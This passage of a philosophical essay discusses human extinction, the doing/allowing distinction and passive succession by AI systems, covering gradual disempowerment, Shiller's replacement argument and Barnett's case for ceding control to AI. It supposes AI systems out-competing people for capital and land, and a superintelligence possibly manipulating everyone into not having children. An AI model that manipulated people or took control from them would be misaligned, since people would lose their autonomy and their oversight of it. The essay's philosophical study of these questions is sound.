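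Other parts of the process are easier to classify. If a factory run by AI systems poisons a river that people drink from, someone is doing harm. If the system in charge has no agency, that is whoever started it. A government that uses armed drones against hungry protesters is also doing harm. One that can afford to feed them but doesn't is allowing harm, though it may be doing harm if they were entitled to the money. A developer who can still switch off a dangerous system is in the same position as the woman with the poisoned teapot, and leaving it on would be worse than merely allowing harm.

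### Do many small acts add up to doing?

In the avalanche story, no single farmer's trees would have saved the village. Still, a harm can be something people do even if each of them contributes very little. If a thousand people each pour a harmless drop of poison into a reservoir and the town falls ill, they have poisoned the town, whereas if they each fail to bring a sandbag and the town floods, they have allowed the flood. The size of the group does not turn allowing into doing. Likewise, when a million companies each replace a few workers, they enable harm on a large scale, but together they are no closer to doing harm than each is alone.

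Companies might reply that their rivals would have replaced the workers anyway. That does not excuse doing harm, just as Sassan was still a murderer when he shot Victor while a second assassin waited to do it. It is a better excuse for a company that only removes a barrier, since keeping its own workers would protect nobody if every other company replaced theirs. But if every company made this excuse, nobody would seem to be responsible.

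An old puzzle about a traveller in the desert raises the same difficulty. One enemy replaces the water in the traveller's canteen with salt. Another, who doesn't know this, steals the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. He never opened the canteen, so the salt did not kill him, and the thief deprived him only of salt. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has suggested that neither enemy caused the death, and that its cause was the fact that the canteen was either emptied or stolen. If she is right, a harm can result from what several people do even though none of them caused it individually. The two enemies are easy to blame, however, because they were trying to kill the traveller, whereas most companies that replace workers with machines are only trying to cut costs.

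Whether people would be allowing gradual disempowerment also depends on whether they could stop it. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as organised resistance. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

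If Jedlička is right, disempowerment is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues think, but if it happened anyway, we could more plausibly say that people had let it happen. If competition made it unstoppable, nobody would be allowing it, because people can't allow something they couldn't have prevented even by acting together. Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, though they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. So people alive now may be the most open to the charge of allowing it, since a later generation that had lost its influence would be unable to intervene.

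### A machine that talks people out of having children

Émile Torres describes an unlikely but possible route to extinction in which a highly persuasive superintelligent machine convinces everyone on Earth that being born is always a net harm and that having children is wrong. People stop having children, and humanity dies out in about 120 years. Torres notes that people who object only to suffering and early death would presumably have no complaint, as long as the machine used good arguments and coerced nobody.

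Extinction here starts with something the machine does, because people would have gone on having children if it had said nothing. But causing humanity's extinction is not the same as harming someone. Suppose a doctor explains the risks of an operation honestly and the patient decides against it. The doctor has influenced the decision but has not interfered with the patient's body. If the doctor invents the risks and the patient dies for lack of the operation, the doctor has harmed the patient, even though the patient made the decision in both cases. Similarly, a machine would leave the decision to people if it gave them sound reasons, but would take it away if it lied or exploited their fears.

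It would be hard to tell whether the machine had persuaded people or tricked them. Bales notes that shaping what people want and believe is a way of having power over them. People who had been tricked would probably feel convinced too, so asking them would not settle it. Philosophers have never persuaded everybody of anything as controversial as the claim that every birth is a harm. If eight billion people came to agree on it within a few years, that would be good evidence that the machine had used more than arguments.

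After the machine has spoken, people deliberately have no children. In Schwenkenbecher's terms, each couple's decision is an omission, because it is intended, rather than an unintended inaction. If each couple only wants to spare its own child, the end of humanity is a side effect. If couples refuse to have children in order to end humanity, they intend that outcome together. Either way, they harm nobody, except perhaps the last people to grow old.

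There is also a milder, more realistic version. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to supply affection and patience that people find hard to get from one another, and they mention the rise of AI romantic partners. If people with such partners had fewer children, the companies selling these partners would have contributed to the decline without arguing for it. Selling people something they want is hardly doing harm, unless the company designed it to keep people away from one another. A company that did so would be a little like the dishonest doctor, since it would be working against its customers' interests while they believed it was helping them.

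### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Nobody need aim at extinction in the cases of falling births and gradual disempowerment. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people should aim at it. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and the decay of old age. His argument relies on two principles:

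- **Future Nonmaleficence Principle.** We should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those future people are.
- **Future Beneficence Principle.** We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do it at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if our choice affects who they are.

The final clause is there because large policies change which people are born. If the world stopped burning coal, people would take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. The people who would have lived in the hotter world would then never exist, so burning coal can't be said to make them worse off, yet most people still think it is wrong.

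With these principles, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Future Nonmaleficence Principle is true.
2. There is no good reason to accept it and reject the Future Beneficence Principle.
3. So the Future Beneficence Principle is true too.
4. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than human beings and use fewer resources.
5. Using the Earth's resources for them would therefore greatly improve the well-being of future generations, at a comparatively low cost to us.
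6. So we should bring about humanity's extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller compares this to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He extends the principle to choosing between human and artificial children. He also answers several objections about what would be lost if artificial creatures replaced humanity, but only the second step bears on doing and allowing.

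An obvious objection to that step is that someone who burns coal makes future lives worse, while someone who declines to make sacrifices merely allows them to be less good than they might have been. Shiller replies that the distinction between doing and allowing is "highly suspect". He cites Bennett and suggests that it seems plausible mainly because it tends to coincide with the distinction between intending and foreseeing. Neither of his principles depends on what anyone intends, so the distinction between intending and foreseeing cannot separate them.

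Shiller argues against the view that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. Since our choices determine who will exist, Shiller says, we can hardly raise or lower the well-being of any particular person in the distant future. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, so a rule against choosing the worse-off one is also a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one.

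Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing have an answer that Shiller does not consider. Sassan's victim would have died anyway, so the shot may not have left him worse off, but Sassan still harmed him. If a person can do harm without making the victim worse off overall, someone burning coal can harm the people whose homes flood in 2200, even if those people would not otherwise have existed. The flood intrudes on their homes and bodies, whereas failing to create happier creatures doesn't intrude on anyone. So one can accept the Future Nonmaleficence Principle for Woollard's kind of reason without having to accept the Future Beneficence Principle.

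Shiller's better argument for his principle is that large policies nearly always have both good and bad effects on the distant future. If we had special reasons not to cause the bad effects and no reasons to cause the good ones, we could hardly adopt any policy, however beneficial. Someone who thinks the distinction between doing and allowing matters morally could answer by giving future benefits some weight, though less than harms. But if the benefits are enormous and people alive now would lose little, even that reduced weight might be enough to require action. The disagreement would then be about how much they would lose if humanity were replaced.

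### Is there a neutral course for the future?

In a footnote, Shiller considers another way to defend the asymmetry. Perhaps history is already heading somewhere, and we must not divert it towards a worse future but need not divert it towards a better one. He connects this with moral inertia, an idea from Sartorio's work on cases where someone can redirect a threat from one person or group to another.

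In *Moral inertia*, Carolina Sartorio discusses a trolley that will kill one person unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill another. Switching it would do no more harm than leaving it alone, but Sartorio thinks that ordinary morality forbids it. She describes this as a pressure not to intervene. *Natural Agents and Status-Quo Bias*, a 2011 blog post that gives the same example, calls it a kind of status quo bias. Kamm has a similar case with five people on each track.

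*Killing, letting die, and normative inertia* develops the related idea that changing course is harder to justify than staying on track. On this view, killing is no worse than letting die, but you still may not kill one person to save another, because killing is no better either. Someone who accepted this could object that actively replacing humanity would change its course without a good enough reason, even if they didn't think doing harm was worse than allowing it.

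Shiller replies that we can describe a trolley's course without mentioning our own choices, but we may not be able to describe humanity's future that way. Whether there are people in the year 3000 depends on how many children people have and what machines they build. Humanity cannot do nothing about its own future, because not having children shapes it just as much as having them does. So we cannot first work out what would happen if humanity did nothing and then ask whether to interfere.

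This is a good point about humanity as a whole, but a weaker one about particular people. For the head of one laboratory, the rest of the world does have a course, which is roughly what other people will do if she leaves them alone, and releasing a virus would divert it. So moral inertia could still count against a small group that replaced everyone else, even if it gives humanity no reason to stay as it is.

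But moral inertia is an awkward principle for people who want humanity to last. World fertility has probably fallen below replacement. If that is humanity's present course, anyone trying to raise birth rates has to justify intervening, and a successionist could use moral inertia to argue for leaving the decline alone. The principle would not show that the decline was good, but it would make stopping it harder to justify.

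### Could Shiller rule out force?

Shiller prefers a gentle extinction to a violent one, though rejecting the distinction between doing and allowing might seem to leave him no reason to. He says that his proposal does not justify forcing a replacement on people and does not involve anyone's suicide. Humanity could end through "generational replacement", in which one generation has artificial children instead of human ones, or through a "gradual petering out", in which each generation is much smaller than the last. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would shrink to one in about 33 generations, or a thousand years.

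The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little, so Shiller says people would need to be able to die out in relative comfort. He thinks this is possible because the last people would have one another and their artificial descendants for company. If the condition sets a firm limit on what people may lose, killing everyone would plainly violate it.

If "comparatively" means compared with the gain, however, the condition protects people much less. Killing eight billion people would take about 320 billion years of life from them. If ten billion artificial creatures each lived happily for a million years, they would enjoy 10,000 trillion years in total, about 31,000 times as many. Shiller thinks the reasons for replacement grow stronger as the benefits accumulate over generations. He therefore needs a limit on harm to people that no gain to future creatures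 can override, or at least one that is very hard to override.

Even a firm limit would not be enough. The principle is about what we should do for future generations, so the limit only means that people need not make large sacrifices for them. Others might still be allowed to impose those sacrifices. In the same way, having no duty to give a stranger your kidney doesn't by itself protect you from someone taking it. Woollard's account protects people from both the duty and the taking, while the cost condition only removes the duty.

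The infertility virus, which would shorten nobody's life, is a good test. If Shiller is right about the comfort of the last generation, people might lose little enough for the cost condition to allow it. His view still rules it out, because he says that nobody should force replacement on people and suggests that a right to reproductive autonomy "may" give them the final say over what kind of children to have. He adds that he is not claiming anyone should be barred from having natural children. He leaves open whether replacing humanity is an obligation, and says only that it would be the "good and decent" thing to do.

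Reproductive autonomy is hard to explain without the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which Shiller rejects. If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, a government that sterilises a woman against her will seems to do nothing worse than one that declines to pay for the fertility treatment she needs, since she has no child either way. Shiller could accept this and say that both are serious wrongs, or that neither is, but most people would find both answers implausible. He could also say that coercion is separately wrong because it shows contempt for the woman's judgement. That would explain why sterilising her is worse, but it would also give the government a stronger reason not to sterilise her than to fund her treatment, which is close to what defenders of the distinction want.

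Shiller can rule out forced replacement only by adding a right against interference to his argument. With that right in place, his plan would probably not lead to extinction, because some people would go on having children, and a small group with large families could keep humanity going indefinitely. This may not trouble him much, since he allows, when discussing diversity, that a token number of people could remain in small communities while most of the Earth's resources went to artificial creatures.

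### Which cases are clear

The table sorts the conduct in these cases.

| Conduct | How to describe it | Is the description disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| A couple have one child. | They harm nobody and, on most views, allow no harm to the child they don't have. | Only by those who think that possible people have claims |
| The last 10,000 people could easily have children, want them and put it off until too late. | Together they allow humanity to end. | Hardly |
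| A government sterilises people or forbids second children. | It does harm. | No |
| Companies replace workers until society no longer needs people. | They enable whatever harm follows. | Yes, since some philosophers count enabling as doing and others as allowing |
| AI systems outbid people for farmland until food is unaffordable. | They may do harm or only compete for resources. | Yes, because it depends on who is entitled to the land and the food |
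| A machine gives everyone sound arguments against having children. | It brings about humanity's end without harming anyone. | Yes, because it is hard to tell persuasion from manipulation |
| Everyone freely carries out Shiller's plan. | They bring about humanity's end deliberately, without harming anyone against their will. | Not as a description, though many would dispute that it is right |
| A laboratory releases an infertility virus to carry out his plan. | It does harm. | No |

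A real decline would probably combine several of these. Couples might have small families for ordinary reasons while companies replaced workers, governments delayed responding to either, and people with a low opinion of humanity encouraged them all. "Letting humanity fade" would describe the governments fairly accurately, but not the companies, which would be removing some of humanity's protection, or any official who stopped people from having the children they wanted.

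## Is the end of humanity any less bad if no one brings it about?

Suppose that a laboratory releases a virus that makes everyone on Earth infertile. People live out their lives, and the last of them dies about 120 years later. Now suppose that the virus instead jumps to people from bats, and a health agency with a cheap remedy fails to distribute it. The last person dies on the same day as before. Quinn and Woollard would find the laboratory's conduct harder to justify than the agency's, but the world that follows is the same in both cases. Anyone who regrets that no people are left has as much reason to regret it in one case as in the other.

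The distinction between doing and allowing harm helps us judge how wrongly somebody acted, but not how bad the result is.

A wrong seems to make its result only slightly worse, if at all. Suppose two people lie injured beside a railway line, one who slipped and one who was pushed, and the ambulance crew can save only one. Hardly anyone thinks the crew should ask which of them was pushed. So even if the wrong makes a world in which someone sterilised humanity worse than one in which humanity died out through neglect, the difference seems to be very small.

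### Three views of the loss

Philosophers disagree about whether the end of humanity would be bad in any way beyond what it did to the people who lived through it. Those who hold the equivalence view think it would not. They equate the badness of extinction with the badness of Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends. The name is confusing, because they don't consider all such processes equally bad and think a massacre would be far worse than a comfortable decline. Torres, who coined the name, mostly agrees with them.

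People who hold a further-loss view think humanity's absence is a loss in addition to any harm in the process of extinction. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for there to be no people than for humanity to continue, but nearly all of them object to killing anyone. Benatar accepts only a dying-extinction, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, has the motto "May we live long and die out".

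| View | Active replacement that kills everyone | Passive succession in which people live out their lives |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad, apart from any hardship for the last generations |
| Further-loss view | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering and because humanity is gone | Bad, and perhaps almost as bad, because humanity is gone |
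| Pro-extinctionist view | Terrible while it happens, though what follows is an improvement | Better than humanity carrying on |

The most famous statement of a further-loss view comes from Henry Sidgwick (1907, first published 1874). As a utilitarian, he thought we should bring about as much happiness as possible. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought that a "universal refusal to propagate the human species" would be the greatest crime conceivable. This crime consists entirely in not having children, so Sidgwick could hardly have excused passive succession on the ground that nobody did anything.

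Parfit's thought experiment compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. It is so much greater because the second war leaves nobody to have descendants, which would be equally true if the surviving one per cent died of natural causes without having children.

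The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and hundred-year lives. Killing everyone now would cause eight billion early deaths and prevent the roughly eight billion births that would still happen in a slow decline at 1.4 children per woman. Even if we count each early death as a whole life lost, active replacement is worse than the slow decline by 16 billion lives, about 0.003 per cent of 500 trillion. Someone who accepts Sagan's figure and adds up lives therefore has to regard the two outcomes as almost equally bad.

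Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. He finds two main explanations of why this matters. One is that there could be a great many more good lives, and the other is that humanity itself is worth conserving.

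Adding up good lives leads to some odd results. In a paper abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton objects that a dreadful future could contain more total happiness than a wonderful one. A trillion people whose lives were barely worth living might together have more happiness than a billion people who lived splendidly, yet saving the first future seems much less important. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) argues that if extinction is bad because of lost happiness, a large enough gain for people alive now could make up for it. On Sagan's figure, each of the eight billion people alive today would have to gain as much happiness as 62,500 good lives contain, which is hard to imagine. But someone who expected humanity to last only a few more generations might think a very comfortable decline was worth it.

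### Does it matter when the end comes?

Handfield notes in *A good exit* that the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for life, so humanity can at most delay its extinction. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that the date doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint. Some generation has to be the last and see its work come to nothing, and it is not obvious why the world would be better if this happened to people born later.

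Everyone dies, but it is normally worse to die at thirty than at eighty, because the person misses fifty years of life. Handfield accepts this account of why death is bad and asks whether early extinction deprives anyone in a similar way. If new happy lives make the world better, early extinction deprives the world of them, and Lenman is wrong. If they don't, nobody misses anything by never being born, and we need only consider the people alive near the end.

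Lenman thinks these people do have reason to be dismayed. He compares them to a couple who were planning to have children and discover that they can't. Scheffler develops a similar idea with two thought experiments, which Danaher describes in his paper on artificial offspring. In one, you will live a normal life, but you know that an asteroid will kill everyone thirty days after your death. In the other, everyone has become infertile, so nobody will die early but no more people will be born. Scheffler thinks many of the things we do would lose much of their point in both cases. For example, someone who had spent her career looking for a cure for cancer would know that there would soon be no one to cure.

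If he is right, the end of humanity can harm people who live long and comfortable lives, so even someone who holds the equivalence view has a reason to object to passive succession. But the reason is weak for anyone alive now, because in a slow decline a cure discovered this decade would still help many patients for centuries, and the loss would fall on the last few generations. An infertility virus would impose that loss on everyone at once, which makes a sudden end worse than a slow one even if neither kills anybody.

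Handfield concludes that the strongest reasons to prolong humanity belong to the people near its end, just as the strongest reasons to save a family business belong to the family. He answers Lenman's point that somebody must be last by arguing that postponing the end always benefits the generation that would have been last. It doesn't wrong the new last generation, who would otherwise never have existed. So if we consider only the people affected, we always have a reason to carry on and no reason to stop.

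The philosopher Mark Johnston has compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, because each generation relies on the next to give its life meaning and the scheme must eventually collapse. Handfield avoids this problem by assuming that our projects need humanity to last only a substantial time after our deaths, not forever. He worries instead that the longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is to meet conditions in which new lives would be so wretched that it would be better not to create them. The people alive then might have to let humanity end at great sacrifice to themselves, and passive succession would be the right choice.

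### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as natural wonders and great works of art are, and that the right response to such a thing is to help it survive. This reason for wanting humanity to last doesn't depend on the number of happy lives or on anyone's projects. A librarian who looks after a unique medieval manuscript has reason to keep it dry but no reason to want as many manuscripts as possible. Similarly, someone who agrees with Frick could be content with a hundred million people, as long as their numbers stopped falling.

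This way of valuing humanity also gives people a reason to resist Shiller's proposal to replace it with happier creatures. G. A. Cohen, whom Mogensen groups with Frick, thought that we should conserve valuable things that already exist. A curator would not burn a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting, and would not be consoled if mice destroyed the Rembrandt and no one was to blame. On this view, the loss of humanity is as great in passive succession as in active replacement.

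*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against valuing humanity for its own sake as well as valuing people's lives, because the two values will inevitably conflict. Suppose humanity would last twice as long if everyone were somewhat poorer. Someone who held both values would have to decide how much poverty humanity's survival is worth. That is a real difficulty, but people face similar choices whenever they spend money on a cathedral roof instead of a hospital, and few conclude that the cathedral has no value.

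The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought the distinction between doing and allowing had no moral weight, suggested that an early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business* develops his idea and separates it from concern for lost welfare. This idea gives people a reason to want humanity to last until it has finished, say, a complete theory of physics, though not necessarily any longer. AI systems could satisfy this reason more easily than the others, since they might finish the physics for us, but they could not make peace between two nations whose people no longer existed.

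### Does anyone have a duty to prevent passive succession?

Most people think that a couple must not conceive a child now if they know it would have a short life of constant pain. Most also think that a couple may decide not to have a child even if they know it would be very happy. Philosophers call the view that we have a duty not to create a miserable person but no duty to create a happy one the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson, who held a version of this view, concluded that people have no obligation to keep humanity going.

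The asymmetry is surprisingly hard to explain. If a child's future misery counts against having it, its future happiness should presumably count in favour. Frick answers with a comparison to promises. You shouldn't make a promise that you can't keep, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. In the same way, he thinks, we have reason to make sure that anyone we create has a good life, and we can fully satisfy that reason by creating nobody. But, as Beard and Kaczmarek object, Frick assumes that merely possible people have no claim to exist.

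Even if he is right, there could still be a duty to keep humanity going. The asymmetry concerns what we owe to a possible child, whereas this duty would be owed to the last generations or would rest on the value of humanity itself. People would also hold it collectively, so no particular woman would be obliged to have a child. Similarly, nobody has to become a midwife, but a government has a duty to make sure its country has midwives, by training and paying people who want the job. It could meet a duty to humanity in the same way, by paying for fertility treatment and for flats where couples can afford to raise children. Taxpayers without children would have to contribute, but they already help to pay for schools.

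It is much harder to justify a ban on contraception, or heavy taxes on childless people, which would also punish those who cannot have children. Someone might object that governments already override people's control over their own bodies when they conscript soldiers to save a country, and that humanity matters more than any country. Conscription is itself hard to justify, but a better reply is that force would almost never be necessary. If half of all women had no children, the population could still hold steady as long as the other half had a little over four on average. Humanity doesn't need its present numbers either. The population could fall from eight billion to 80 million before levelling off, and many people who care about humanity's survival would not mind.

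A harder case is one in which only 10,000 people remain and none of them wants children. Sidgwick would presumably have thought it right to force some of them to have children, if their refusal really was the greatest conceivable crime. Most people would surely let humanity end instead. They may think that humanity's absence would be less bad than Sidgwick thought, or that a woman has the right to decide about her own body however much is at stake. Either way, the duty to prevent passive succession would not extend to using force.

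### Can AI systems make up for the loss?

In passive succession, AI systems remain after humans are gone, and some philosophers would not call that extinction. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement, and she thinks that what counts as extinction depends on what we value about human beings. Two people who both say that humanity must survive might therefore disagree completely about whether machines should replace us.

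The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a peaceful and gradual loss of human power could be good. He compares people today with aristocrats at the start of the industrial revolution. The aristocrats could have obstructed industry and perhaps kept their position for a few more decades. But they were individuals with differing interests, and many of them did well out of the new factories while their class lost power. Most other people were eventually better off too. Barnett thinks AI systems may also have interests that count morally, and that we should let them take control of the future, as we let our children, so long as they do it peacefully and lawfully.

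An aristocrat's granddaughter could join the new ruling class by marrying a factory owner, but people cannot easily join a class of AI systems, although Barnett suggests that they might upload their minds. His critics also doubt that people and AI systems would have anything to trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answers that retired people already live well on savings and state pensions, and that humans could live the same way on the land and companies they own.

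The critics reply that AI systems would invest more successfully than people and end up owning everything. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all capital and their share grows by 3 per cent a year, while the AI systems' 1 per cent grows by 6 per cent. If nobody spends any capital, people will own less than 2 per cent of the total after 300 years. They will also be about 7,000 times richer than at the start, so Barnett could say they are worse off only relative to the AI systems. But their wealth would help them little if they needed more of something that machines cannot manufacture, such as farmland, because they would be bidding against owners with more than fifty times as much money.

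People would then depend on the law to protect what they had. Barnett points out that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet we don't live in constant fear of it. One critic asks whether chimpanzees could have set up laws to keep humans out of their forests. The comparison is a little unfair, because people, unlike chimpanzees, would write the first laws that AI systems lived under. But laws last only while those with power want to keep them. The strong protect the weak partly because they may be weak themselves one day, and a superintelligent system might never expect to become weak.

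Barnett also defends only humanity's loss of power. To defend full passive succession, in which no people remain, he would need a further reason to think that AI systems could make up for their absence.

### Artificial offspring

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, offers such a reason. He builds on Scheffler's idea that our lives depend for much of their meaning on those who come after us, whom he calls the collective afterlife. The term has nothing to do with heaven. His argument has five steps:

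1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to ensure a collective afterlife.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to ensure one than having biological children.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

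Danaher has in mind beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who would share our values and carry on our science and art but would be much harder to kill. They would not need oxygen and might live long enough to travel between the stars, so they could leave before the Sun destroyed the Earth. Women would not have to bear the burdens of pregnancy to create them. He doesn't claim that anyone has an overall obligation to make them, and he thinks people could go on having ordinary children at the same time.

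To show that such beings could sustain the meaning of our lives, Danaher repeats Scheffler's thought experiment with androids instead of people. In his version, the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings like Data, and a disaster will wipe them out thirty days after you die. Danaher thinks you would feel much the same despair as if they were human. Perhaps you would, but this would show only that people could care about artificial beings, not that they would accept them in place of humans. A father might grieve as much for his second child as for his first without thinking that either could replace the other.

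Danaher also says that artificial offspring matter to his argument because of how they affect us. Benatar objects that having children to make life easier for people already alive uses the children as mere means, and this objection might apply here too. Few of the AI systems in passive succession would qualify as such offspring. A system that ran a port, for example, would not carry on anyone's love of music. Danaher thinks our successors should have abilities within or only slightly beyond the human range, since otherwise they might not care about the same things we do.

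### If the successors feel nothing

These arguments become much weaker if AI systems have no experiences. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to count only human happiness, and like other utilitarians he included every being capable of pleasure or pain. He would therefore have had to accept that happy AI systems could replace us without loss, and that enough of them would be an improvement. But he would have seen no value in the cities and laboratories of AI systems that felt nothing. Barnett likewise thinks the line between beings that feel and beings that don't matters far more than the line between humans and machines. If AI systems felt nothing, he could defend the loss of human power only by showing that it was good for humans.

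Danaher replies that we can never be certain that other people are conscious either. We infer it from their behaviour, and he thinks we should judge artificial offspring by the same standard. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and came into the world in the same way. A chatbot trained on billions of pages of human writing would probably talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, so its talk is much weaker evidence of feelings than a person's.

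Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, would be sorry to lose it even if the AI systems that followed were happy. A pro-extinctionist who wants an end to suffering should prefer AI systems that feel nothing, because replacing eight billion people who suffer with eighty billion AI systems that suffer would make things worse.

Nobody knows whether successor AI systems would have experiences. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that they would, and that in that case 100 billion of them would each live as well as a person would. Someone who multiplied happiness by its probability would be indifferent between that future and one with ten billion people, even though there is a nine in ten chance that the AI systems' world would contain nobody who could enjoy anything. An agent that killed everyone within a year would make that gamble irreversible. In a slow decline, people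 would have centuries to find out whether the machines felt anything, and they could change their minds as long as some of them could still have children.
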